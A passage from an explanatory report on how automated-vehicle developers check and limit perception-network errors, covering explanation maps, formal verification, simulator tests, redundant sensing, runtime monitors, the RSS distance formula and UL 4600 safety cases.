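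Similar maps are already common in driving research, but their reliability is in doubt. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025) raise this problem for networks that label every pixel of a road scene in *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*. Even a reliable map is ambiguous, because a highlighted region doesn't show whether the network uses an object's shape or its texture, as Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*.

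### Naming what the pixels show

*C-DFF* (2026), an earlier paper from the same project as Safaei's, turns the map into a list of named things. A separate network assigns every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, pole, sky or rider. The software then lays the map and the class labels over the same grid of 16 by 16 cells. The importance of class k is its average brightness on the map:

c_k = (sum of M over the cells labelled k) / (number of cells labelled k)

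Suppose the road fills 80 cells with a total of 0.80, and poles fill 4 cells with a total of 0.12. Dividing each total by its number of cells gives the road a score of 0.01 and the poles 0.03, so the steering is three times as sensitive to a patch of pole as to an equal patch of road. Without the division, large surfaces would nearly always score highest.

The names come from the labelling network, so they describe where the evidence lies in human terms, not which concepts the driving network has formed. Glare and reflections are not among the 19 classes, so a network that steers by a reflection on wet asphalt would appear to rely on "road", which would be falsely reassuring. Scores for small objects are also unreliable. A distant pedestrian fills only a cell or two, so the pedestrian's score is mostly noise.

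### Proving a limit between two images

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs that tests miss. For example, a toy network might have two neurons and one input, the fog strength s, which ranges from 0 (clear) to 1 (dense). Neuron A computes max(0, 2s − 1), neuron B computes max(0, s), and the steering error is A − B. A tester who drives only in clear air and in dense fog measures an error of zero both times and misses the error of −0.5 in half-strength fog.

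Bound propagation sends the whole range of s through the network at once. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the error must lie between −1 and 1. That range is sure to contain every possible error, but it is wider than necessary because A and B never reach opposite extremes at the same s. If the software cuts the fog range into 16 pieces and bounds each one separately, the result is −0.5625 to 0.0625, close to the true range of −0.5 to 0. A car that can tolerate an error of 0.6 is then provably safe at every fog level on the scale. For a car that can tolerate only 0.4, the proof fails because the error can reach −0.5.

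Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied a more refined version to four small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. On each of two roads, a motorway and a city road, one network had trained only in clear conditions and the other in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The researchers rendered a clear and a disturbed image from exactly the same position and blended them:

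x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_disturbed − x_clear)

The permitted error is derived from the car's motion. The car has 0.67 metres to spare on either side of its lane. At 20 miles per hour, a steering error of 0.84 degrees that lasts 1.85 seconds uses up this margin. Brief errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the software bounds the average error along the route. The table compares the proofs with simulated drives.

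| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, clear only | Stayed in lane, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Motorway, all conditions | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved |
| City road, clear only | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| City road, all conditions | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, proved |

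The proof result matched the drive in 10 of 12 cases, and no car left its lane after a successful proof. The motorway results agree partly because Ghalan and colleagues chose the 1.85 seconds by looking at when cars on that road began to leave their lane. They used the same value for the city road. In the low-sun case proved on the city road, the car used its whole margin, to within rounding.

The two mismatches arise because the proof covers more cases than a drive can. On the city road, the calculation lets the strength of the fog differ at each of 133 positions and assumes that it always pushes the steering the same way. Testing every combination of ten strengths across those positions would take 10^133 drives, while the calculation takes minutes. Real fog seldom varies this way, so a failed proof does not mean that the car will leave its lane.

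For the city-road network trained only in clear conditions, the calculated error was 69 per cent of the limit in full-strength fog and 37 per cent in full low sun. The error peaked at intermediate strengths, reaching 101 per cent of the limit at 0.41 on the fog scale and 187 per cent at 0.60 on the low-sun scale. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the car's lane departures in both conditions to these peaks. But the car drove those laps at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit, so something else must have contributed. The team has not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, so the results there are only suggestive.

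The networks are tiny and steer without having to detect anything. The largest has about 100,000 neurons and takes a small, cropped image as input. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) notes that exact verification is NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast as networks grow, so practical tools compute looser bounds. Researchers have compared such tools in a yearly competition since 2020. According to *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), the networks that are relatively easy to verify are small controllers that take a few numbers from perception, such as position and speed.

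Besides size, another difficulty with perception is that proving a network detects every pedestrian would require a mathematical description of all images that contain one, whereas a steering limit is just a number. Most research instead considers slight changes to every pixel of a given image. Ghalan and colleagues observe that a range of changes wide enough to include night also includes pictures that no camera could take. Their blends of images avoid most of this problem, but an equal mix of a clear and a foggy picture differs slightly from what a camera would see in thinner fog. They first tried a standard physical formula for fog, which looked fairly similar to the simulator's fog but affected the network far more strongly. They left out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random.

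### How far a causal account has got

A full account of the network would follow its computation from pixels to output in terms a person can understand. Mechanistic interpretability tries to build this account from the bottom up by identifying groups of neurons that each carry out a recognisable step. One expert with a background in neuroscience, whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed, doubted that this could succeed. This expert thought the only true explanation was the complete calculation, which engineers can already see but which is too long to understand. Jack Lindsey reports in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a language model's mechanisms has proved difficult.

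A less ambitious causal model treats the network as a single unit and describes which conditions change its behaviour, much as Bosch's diagram did for traffic density. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) tried this at NVIDIA with a driving model that outputs a path and a short written reason. They applied seven disturbances, including fog, motion blur and a blocked sensor, to 1,996 recorded clips and used an algorithm to work out which disturbances changed the path.

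The algorithm found a causal link for only three of the seven disturbances, while a plain comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips showed an effect for all seven. With a looser statistical threshold, the algorithm also found a link for fog, but never for motion blur, rain or the blocked sensor. The researchers then tried to infer from later signals which disturbance had caused a failure. They were right 30.4 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 30.8 per cent they would have achieved by always naming the most common disturbance.

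### The same output from different evidence

Image maps have a more immediate use in checking simulators. A team might accept a synthetic image because it looks right and the network gives the same output for it as for the real image. The network could still be steering by the lane lines in the real image and by an oddity in the sky in the synthetic one. A later change to the sky would alter the steering in simulation but not on the road.

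Safaei and colleagues measured how often evidence shifts in this way. They took 96 images from KITTI, a dataset of real recordings from a car, whose scenes already had computer-graphics copies. Ten image generators each produced a version of every scene from a colour-coded plan of its objects. Three networks then processed the real and generated images: one outputs a steering value, one marks the area the car can drive on, and one marks lane lines. This gave 2,880 comparisons.

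For each comparison, the researchers scored how well the two outputs agreed. The steering score is exp(−|θ_r − θ_s| / 0.2), where θ_r and θ_s are the steering values for the real and the synthetic image, so identical steering scores 1. For the other networks they scored how well the marked areas or lines matched. They also computed a counterfactual map for each image, averaged it over 16 by 16 cells, and took the mean squared difference between the maps as the distance between the evidence used:

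D = (1/256) · Σ (M_real − M_synthetic)²

They then used rank correlation to compare how output agreement and the distance D order the cases. If matching outputs reliably meant matching evidence, cases with high agreement would have a small D, and the correlation would be close to −1.

| Network | Rank correlation, 96 scenes | 95% interval | Rank correlation, 60 further scenes | Faithful-looking image, shifted evidence |
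|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | +0.10 to +0.34 | −0.07 | 163 of 960 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 | −0.05 | 116 of 960 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.02 | −0.02 | 147 of 960 |

All three correlations are weak, and the one for steering has the wrong sign, since image pairs with closely matching steering had, if anything, slightly less similar evidence. Three of the ten generators produced visibly poor images, but leaving them out did not strengthen the correlations. Comparing the networks' internal activations on the two images is a more obvious way to look inside, but it did not predict whether the evidence had changed either.

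The last column counts cases that ranked high both on a combination of visual similarity and output agreement and on evidence distance. There were 426, or 14.8 per cent. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 389 cases, or 13.5 per cent, would have met the rule by chance. The excess of 37 is statistically significant but small. More importantly, the count is far from the zero that would be expected if a faithful-looking image guaranteed that the network used the same evidence.

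The 14.8 per cent is not an estimate of how often a simulator is misleading, because the rule uses ranks and would pick out some cases even if every shift were tiny. "High" output agreement is also relative, and in many of these pairs the outputs did not match well to begin with. The average score was only 0.32 for steering and 0.12 for lane lines, and the lane-line case that Safaei and colleagues show as an example of good agreement scored 0.20.

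Across the 96 scenes, poles, traffic lights and vegetation mattered less in the synthetic images than in the real ones. Sky and buildings seemed to matter more, though that could be chance. The researchers trained some of the generators to preserve the evidence, but found no significant improvement over the generator without this training. They had found a significant improvement in an earlier experiment that used a lighter method of adjustment.

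### Planting a false cue

A weak correlation could also mean that the maps are mostly noise. To check, the researchers deliberately made a network that gave correct outputs for the wrong reason.

The experiment used two copies of the steering network and a set of road images with a small patch added to the top left of each. For the first copy, the patch's brightness encoded the correct steering value, and the link between the road and the correct value was scrambled, so the copy could learn only from the patch. The second copy was trained on images where the patch's brightness carried no information, so it had to keep using the road.

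They then confirmed that the training had worked. The patch copy's steering correlated with the patch's brightness at 0.99 and hardly changed when they swapped the road. The road copy's steering correlated with the original network's at 0.92.

On 60 new images, the patch encoded whatever the original network would output. The patch copy therefore steered like the original without using the road, and testing their outputs could not distinguish the two copies.

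| | Original | Road copy | Patch copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement with the original | – | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Map weight inside the patch, where 1 is chance | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Evidence distance from the original | – | 0.00023 | 0.00049 |

The maps distinguished the two copies. On all 60 images, the patch copy's map had more than twice as much weight inside the patch as the road copy's, and its evidence was about twice as far from the original's. This is good evidence that the method can detect a network that gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

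The result is weaker evidence that a person could identify the reason from a single map. The patch covers 4.9 per cent of the image, so 3.5 times chance is about 17 per cent of the map's total weight. The other 83 per cent lay outside the patch, although the network barely used anything there. The researchers also knew where to look, whereas an engineer with an unfamiliar network would see a somewhat brighter top-left corner and have to guess that it mattered. The patch was in a part of the image with little road, and Safaei and colleagues have not yet tested one that overlaps the road.

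The control worked only for steering. A similar control failed for the drivable-area and lane-line networks, which output a whole image instead of one number. For those networks, the researchers added a mark of increasing strength to the synthetic images and saw the evidence distance rise. This is a weaker check because almost any change to an image would have that effect.

They also repeated the comparison on the 60 further scenes with gradient saliency in place of counterfactual maps. Output agreement was again a poor guide to evidence, but the two methods often disagreed about which image pairs had shifted. The rank correlation between their distances was 0.87 for the drivable-area network, 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. At least one of the methods therefore probably ranks many steering cases wrongly, although steering is the one network for which the planted patch had shown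 that the counterfactual method works.

Another check replaced the steering network's trained parameters with random numbers. If the maps showed only what the network had learned, they should have changed completely, but the new maps still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the old ones. Part of each map evidently reflects the input image.

Safaei and colleagues therefore offer the method as a screen, not a safety verdict. A large distance is a reason to inspect a scene or distrust a simulated test, while a small distance removes only one concern about one network on one set of images. Screening the whole benchmark takes only about 50 minutes.

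### Whether a safety argument needs an explanation

The case for mechanism evidence starts with the limits of testing. Ghalan and colleagues argue that no amount of data covers all the ways a disturbance can appear. A random sample can support conclusions about untested cases without any insight into the network, but a large enough sample may take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Engineers who choose their tests instead of sampling at random assume that if one input passes, similar inputs will too, which one of Fresz's interviewees called the "uniformity hypothesis". But nobody knows which inputs a perception network treats as similar. A proof can replace the assumption, though so far only for narrow ranges of inputs and small networks.

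Another premise is that a network that gives a right answer for the wrong reason will eventually give a wrong one. For example, a network that finds pedestrians partly by the stripes of the crossing beneath them would do well on a test set full of crossings and badly where people cross elsewhere. According to Fresz and colleagues, ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether a network's decisions rest on relevant data or on artefacts, and developers can make this a pass-or-fail criterion. An engineer who already suspects the stripes can check without looking inside the network, by testing it on pedestrians away from crossings. This suggests that an explanation is mainly useful for pointing her to a test she might not have thought to run.

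Explanations may also help after a failure. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) argues that opacity hinders diagnosis. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Anton Kuznietsov of the Technical University of Darmstadt and his colleagues say that explainable AI can help developers detect failures and assess safety. The unexplained label changes before the Tempe crash are an example of behavior that explanations might help diagnose.

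Priyadershi and colleagues go further and argue that the standards already require causal evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to analyse how a triggering condition leads to an AI error and then to a hazard. SHAP, the most common explanation method in driving research, instead ranks inputs by how much each contributed to an output. In one of their cases, on the approach to a stop signal, a change in brightness moved the planned path by 32 metres, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth. They derived 19 criteria from four publications and found that only causal methods produce the right type of evidence for identifying hazards, managing data and investigating incidents.

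This argument depends on a strict definition of "cause", based on what would happen if someone intervened. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that a looser definition would admit more methods. They also did the scoring themselves. Their experiment weakens the practical conclusion, since the causal model missed four disturbances that a simple comparison found. They accept that a method of the wrong type can be more useful for spotting candidate causes, as long as nobody presents its output as causal evidence.

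Sceptics mainly object that explanations may be false. Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on explainable AI and certification in early 2024, all based in or originally from Germany, Austria or Switzerland. Many had successfully used explanations to find errors and biases during development. Few expected explanations to help much with certification, because different methods can explain the same decision differently and some give a different explanation on each run. Two interviewees also warned that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but assume that the evidence is correct, so existing procedures would not catch an explanation that was unintentionally wrong. The planted patch partly answers this objection by testing an explanation method against a known truth, but it did so for only one network and one kind of cue.

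Others focus on whether people are protected, since a pedestrian is safe if the car detects her, whatever the reason. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) bases its safety argument on the measured reliability of the learned components. One of Fresz's interviewees suspected that certifiers will eventually have to ask only whether a system is likely to reduce deaths and injuries. This position is strong for a fleet with a long record, but weaker before release, when there is no record, and after each retraining, when the record belongs to a different network. Some researchers support both kinds of evidence. Xingyu Zhao, for example, co-wrote both the statistical framework for scenario-based testing and the study with the planted patch.

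UL 4600 calls for a credible explanation of why the vehicle is safe but prescribes no particular technology, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. A developer may therefore try to explain the vehicle's safety without explaining how its neural network works.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two veteran dependability researchers, accept the main premise on each side. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they hold that engineers need a near-complete understanding of how any critical component behaves, and that this is infeasible for machine learning, so safety should not depend critically on a perception network. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they urge engineers to aim for the "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". In a car, that means surrounding the network with simpler parts that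 engineers understand and that can limit the harm when the network is wrong.

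## Limiting the damage of a perception error while driving

An automated vehicle can protect against its perception network's errors with better sensors, slower driving, or software that keeps a safe distance or checks the network's output.

### Better sensing, slower driving and handing over

Whenever the risk is too high, developers turn to Clause 8 of the ISO standard, which lists system modifications, functional restrictions and handing over authority among the possible measures. They can modify the system by adding a sensor, for example. For snow or fog, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues suggest a type of sensor that the weather disturbs less, or a device that measures the fog.

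A functional restriction makes the car less dependent on the network without changing the network. Suppose the car in the low-sun example slows from 50 to 30 kilometres per hour in glare, and the network detects the woman only when she is 15 metres away. With half a second to react and the same firm braking as before, the car stops in about 10 metres. If it had stayed at 50, it would have hit her at about 35 kilometres per hour. If the network never detects her, the car hits her at 30 instead of 50, with 36 per cent of the kinetic energy.

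The car has to recognise glare before it can slow down for it. It can calculate the sun's direction from the time and the car's position and heading, without using the neural network, but it would then also slow down on overcast afternoons. Fog and spray can't be predicted this way, so the car needs a sensor to detect them and software to interpret the readings.

BMW restricted its first Level 3 system to motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how the company assessed that system, includes a simplified example of how developers might choose such a restriction. The developers of a Level 3 car estimate how often a wrong lane change would injure someone, then calculate how low the sensors' failure rate would have to be. The required rate looks unrealistically low, so they drop automatic lane changes. The framework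 also allows the car to slow down or ask the driver to take over in heavy rain. This works for rain because the car can detect it early, which it cannot do for a pedestrian it has missed.

### A minimum distance to the car ahead

A safety envelope is a set of limits on distance and speed that simple software enforces, whatever the planner prefers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They work at Mobileye, a supplier of driving technology. For two cars travelling one behind the other, the minimum safe distance is

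d = max(0, v_r·t + ½·a·t² + (v_r + a·t)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B))

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as B, while the rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time t and only then brakes, at b or harder.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second, with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres while responding and 44.1 metres while braking from 21 metres per second. The front car needs 25 metres to stop. The minimum distance is therefore 10.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres.

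If the rear car starts at a safe distance and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too short, it never hits the car ahead, provided that car brakes no harder than B. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved this by induction, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed it with a machine-checked proof. Setting B to infinity would remove the condition, but the rear car would then have to keep 54 metres away, as if every vehicle ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values. The prescribed braking can be harsh, as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes, so developers usually want a planner that seldom needs it.

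Like the simple braking controller in the first section, this formula is easy to check but gets its inputs from perception. If the network overestimates the front car's speed by 10 per cent, the calculated distance shrinks from 29.35 to 24.1 metres. If the network misses the front car, the software has no distance to enforce.

RSS includes a rule for objects hidden from the car's sensors. Near a parked van, the car must allow for a pedestrian hidden behind the van and moving at a reasonable speed. This rule would not have helped the woman in the pale coat, because nothing stood between her and the camera, and the car's world model showed that stretch of road as visible and empty.

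### Two channels and a patch of fog

A second, separate way of detecting objects can allow the safety envelope to work even when the first misses something. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues against the usual practice of merging camera, radar and lidar data into one world model, because the sensors then overlap but are not independent. It recommends separate channels, so that a car could continue on radar and lidar alone if mud covered the camera.

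Suppose each of two channels misses one object in 10,000, and the car reacts if either channel detects the object. If their errors are independent, both miss the same object once in 100 million encounters. Then suppose that one encounter in 1,000 happens in fog, where each channel misses 5 per cent of objects. In the table, each channel's overall miss rate is still one in 10,000.

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Missed by each channel | Missed by both | Contribution to joint misses |
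|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0000025 |
| No fog | 0.999 | 0.00005 | 0.0000000025 | 0.0000000025 |
| All | 1 | 0.0001 | | 0.0000025 |

Both channels now miss the same object about once in 400,000 encounters, 250 times as often as they would if their errors were fully independent. Even this rate assumes that their errors are independent within the fog.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general formula. If each channel misses objects with a small probability p and their errors have the correlation ρ, the probability that both miss is approximately

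ρ·p + p²

In the fog example, ρ is only about 0.025, yet the first term is 250 times the second. To benefit fully from redundancy, developers would need a correlation about as small as p. Proving that the correlation is this small takes roughly as much data as testing the combined system directly, or about 300 million encounters for a rate of one joint miss in 100 million.

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured a correlation of between 0.57 and 0.74 between pairs of neural networks that classified small pictures of letters, animals and vehicles. Using separate training data lowered the correlation most, while changing the network design hardly affected it. At a correlation of 0.6, a second channel would prevent only about 40 per cent of the first one's misses. A camera and a radar should do better, because these were simple networks given the same picture, but the experiment did not measure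 that combination.

A car that reacts to either of two channels also reacts to the ghost objects of both. Many designs therefore use three channels and brake when two agree. In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, radar, camera and lidar each have their own neural network, trained on separate data. Each channel checks for a safe distance like the one in RSS and can request emergency braking. In the framework's example, a car has stopped halfway into the lane, and the system may fail to react at most once in 2 million encounters. Showing this for the whole system would take about 2 million trials without a failure. With three independent channels, each could miss one such car in about 2,450, which is far easier to test.

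But the obstacle in this example is stationary, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* acknowledges that radar and lidar software both sometimes have difficulty telling stationary objects from the background. A correlation of just 0.01 between those two channels would raise the failure rate to about nine times the limit. To address this, BMW looks for such common causes in track experiments and includes them in the risk calculation. This works for causes the engineers have identified.

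Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that fog makes a camera miss objects but makes a lidar detect objects that aren't there, so the two rarely make the same mistake. The lidar's false detections would also force the car to slow down, which makes an unnecessary emergency stop less dangerous. They allow for some dependence in their calculation by assuming that two channels fail together at most c times as often as independent ones would. In the fog example, c would have to be 250.

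*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a frozen frame, a delay or a slight misalignment between sensors can corrupt the combined data even when each sensor appears healthy.

### Monitors and their missed cases

A runtime monitor checks whether another component's output can be trusted while the vehicle is driving. It can look for low confidence, inputs unlike the training data, or contradictions. If the network detects a pedestrian in the shade of a building and loses her when she steps into the glare, a check over time will find a track that ends in the middle of the road. This check can't help if the network never detected her, because there is no track. A comparison between sensors might find lidar reflections where the camera network detects only empty road, unless the lidar software has already discarded them as background.

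In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) measured how well monitors detect missed objects. They used a standard lidar detector and nuScenes, a set of recordings from real streets. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in a strip 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car, or placed one more than 3 metres from its true position. This happened in 918 of 6,019 test frames. Their own monitor is a small neural network that receives statistics about the detector's internal activations. The table shows how often each monitor gave the error frame the higher alarm score in pairs of one error frame and one correct frame. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

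| Monitor | Error frame scored higher |
|---|---|
| Low confidence of the detector | 43.6% |
| Distance from frames that the detector handled correctly | 61.7% |
| Trained monitor, one frame | 68.6% |
| Trained monitor, four successive frames | 70.4% |

The detector's confidence predicted errors less accurately than random guessing, probably because errors are more common in crowded scenes, where the detector also assigns high confidence to at least one object.

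An unfamiliar-looking frame was only a weak sign of missed objects. Unfamiliarity worked far better in Schmidt and colleagues' test with Indian street images, but that was an easier task. The nuScenes test frames come from the same collection as the training frames, and many of the missed objects were probably hidden or distant ones in ordinary-looking scenes. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs can warn that the car has left the conditions it was trained for, but it offers little protection against errors within those conditions.

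Even the best monitor gave too many false alarms to control a car. To flag 95 per cent of the error frames, it also had to flag 76 per cent of the correct ones. A car that slowed down at every alarm would do so in almost four frames out of five, and the monitor would still miss about 46 error frames. With a stricter threshold, it flagged only 24 per cent of the correct frames but missed half of the errors. Yatbaz and colleagues describe it as an additional signal that takes little computation, and do not propose it as a safety mechanism on its own. Some of the errors were also harmless, since a misplaced car at the edge of the strip may not affect the driving.

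### Acting on the riskiest plausible situation

Software can correct the network's output instead of raising an alarm. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tried this in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* on a simulated driver-assistance function that keeps the car in its lane and behind the vehicle ahead. Two neural networks estimated the distance to that vehicle and the car's position in the lane.

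A second neural network was trained on 5,000 pairs of true situations and perception network outputs, recorded in 20 kinds of weather. It takes an output and returns a range of true situations that could have produced it. During driving, the software picks the riskiest situation in the range and steers and brakes as if it were true. For example, if the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead is 30 metres and the range runs from 22 to 34, the car behaves as if the distance were 22 metres.

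Miao and colleagues proved that this keeps the car safe if the controller is safe when perception is perfect, any action that is safe in a riskier situation is also safe in a less risky one, and the range always contains the true situation.

They then tested 54 combinations of three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but only in the nine with clear skies when it used the neural networks. In the other 45, it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead, although the controllers already included RSS braking. The correction made 33 of these 45 cases (73 per cent) safe and added only 2.8 per cent to the driving time on average.

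In all 12 failures, the true situation had at some point been outside the range, so the guarantee no longer applied. This probably doesn't fully explain the failures, because the range contained the truth only 91.2 per cent of the time on separate test data. At that rate, the true situation would almost certainly fall outside the range at some point in a drive of a few hundred steps, so it presumably did in many of the 33 successful drives too. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering controller and none with another, which suggests that some controllers tolerate such lapses better.

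The proof moves the problem from the perception networks to the network that corrects them, because that network also learned from a limited set of examples. The proof's description of the world contains only a lane and one vehicle ahead, so it would have to be changed to cover pedestrians.

### Coming to a stop

If an automated driving system can no longer drive safely and nobody takes over, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually stopping the car. Something has to trigger the manoeuvre, such as a failed sensor, a rain detector or a monitor's alarm, but the low-sun example has no such signal.

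The stopping manoeuvre also relies on perception. To pull over, the car has to detect whether the hard shoulder is clear. It can stop in its lane with less information, but other drivers may then run into it.

The stop can also fail for the same reason that made it necessary. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, a car is designed to brake to a halt if it detects that its steering control has failed. On a slippery road, the steering may fail because the tyres have lost their grip, which also prevents the brakes from slowing the car quickly enough.

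## The safety case under UL 4600 and in regulation

Before an automated car carries passengers, someone has to judge from its tests, restrictions and backup channels whether it is safe enough. Developers set out their reasons for considering it safe in a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces the definition to a British defence standard, and the idea is older than automated cars.

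### A small safety case

Suppose a developer claims that its car avoids pedestrians at night within its ODD, which covers lit city streets at up to 50 kilometres per hour and excludes fog, snow and heavy rain. To make the claim measurable, the developer specifies that the car hits a pedestrian at most once in 10 million kilometres of night driving. All the figures in this example are invented. Collisions are too rare to count before release, so the developer divides the claim into five smaller ones that it can check.

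| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car drives only inside its ODD | Map limits, tests of the rain and fog sensors |
| A pedestrian crosses its path at most once every 10 km | Recordings from the streets in the ODD |
| The perception network detects all but 1 in 1,000 of these pedestrians from at least 30 m away | 3,000 staged crossings at night, none detected late |
| After a detection at 30 m or more, the car stops or steers around the person | Simulation with a perfect object list, braking tests on a track, an ISO 26262 analysis of the brakes |
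| A late detection ends in a collision at most once in 1,000 cases | Simulated late detections at various distances |

The 30 metres allow for the 23 metres that the car needs to stop from 50 kilometres per hour. Three thousand crossings without a late detection are just enough to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. Multiplying the three rates gives the main claim:

(1/10) · (1/1,000) · (1/1,000) = 1/10,000,000 collisions per kilometre

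A reviewer then notices in photographs of the staged crossings that the pedestrians were employees wearing reflective vests, as the company's safety rules required. The numbers in the test report are correct, but reflective vests shine in headlights, so the 3,000 crossings are poor evidence about people in dark coats. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. This one removes the support for the third sub-claim and therefore for the main claim, however good the rest of the evidence is. The developer can repeat the crossings in ordinary clothes, add a thermal camera, or slow the car down at night.

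The weak point was the inference from the crossings the developer staged to those the car will meet. Every argument from behavioural evidence relies on an inference like this. Mechanism evidence could also support it. If engineers could show that the network recognises people by their outline, however brightly they reflect light, the crossings by people in vests would also count as evidence about people in dark coats. Current methods cannot reliably show this for a full-sized perception network.

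Developers can also overlook the detection step. UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) reports a short example from a presentation by Carnegie Mellon University professor Phil Koopman, in which the car avoids pedestrians by manoeuvring around those it has detected or, if it can't, by stopping. Both work only if the car has detected the pedestrian, so a full safety case would need a separate claim about detection.

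### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 sets rules for safety cases like this one. Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that consumers know for its product safety standards, publishes it. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, explained in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. "We're standardizing the safety case."

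UL 4600 is goal-based. It describes what the developer must argue for and leaves the technical means open. Each clause contains a requirement and a list of topics to consider, called prompts, which range from mandatory to recommended. The prompts include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black pieces of tyre on fresh black asphalt. The first edition ran to 281 pages, but developers may skip whatever does not apply to their vehicle.

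UL 4600 requires developers to argue that their combination of analysis, simulation, track tests and road tests is sufficient, according to UL (2023), a company that sells assessments against the standard. They must make this argument for the first version and for every software update, so they must renew it when they retrain a perception network. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) points out that the standard has no pass mark for safety. It also does not require lidar or a minimum number of test miles.

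For perception, the developer must credibly argue that the car will detect and classify the relevant objects within the ODD, using whatever sensors it has. Hoss and colleagues examined the draft that the standard's committee voted on, which contained separate claims about sensing, perception and machine learning. To support the claim that perception was acceptable, developers had to provide at least the false negative and false positive rates. The developer chooses the limits for these rates, such as the 1 in 1,000 in the small safety case.

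The safety case applies only within the stated ODD, and many of the prompts concern unusual features of that ODD. Prompts are also the standard's main protection against unknown hazards before release. If one company learns that its cars fail to detect black tyre pieces, a new prompt can lead all the others to check for the same problem. But a prompt list cannot include a condition nobody has thought of, or a weakness peculiar to one trained network.

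UL 4600 has an unusual definition of "safe", which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes as an acceptable remaining risk for the whole vehicle, as defined by the safety case. The people who write the safety case therefore also decide what "safe" means in it. But the standard strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. Otherwise, 200 separate hazards that each kill one person per billion kilometres may all look negligible, even though together they kill one person every 5 million kilometres.

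Experts from the development team first assess the technical content. An independent assessor then mainly checks that the safety case is complete and that each claim can be traced to its evidence, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. That document has no official status, and Koopman's fellow committee members did not vote on it. The assessor can be an employee of the company. A company that conforms receives no special certificate.

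### From the Tempe crash to the third edition

Work on UL 4600 began at an Underwriters Laboratories event on 26 April 2018, about a month after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Mike Wagner, chief executive of the safety company Edge Case Research, gave a talk there on automated vehicles and then discussed a standard with Deborah Prince of Underwriters Laboratories. A draft followed in March 2019. A panel of 31 experts, from carmakers, insurers, universities, the US Department of Transportation and a consumer group, approved the first edition, which appeared on 1 April 2020.

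The second edition, of 15 March 2022, revised the requirements for safety cases, hazards, assessment, sensors and object tracking, according to Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022). The third, of 17 March 2023, added automated lorries, set requirements for what a vehicle does after a crash, and defined one kind of safety performance indicator more precisely. According to the FAQ, a new edition was expected every year or two, but in mid-2026 the American National Standards Institute's web store still listed the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent.

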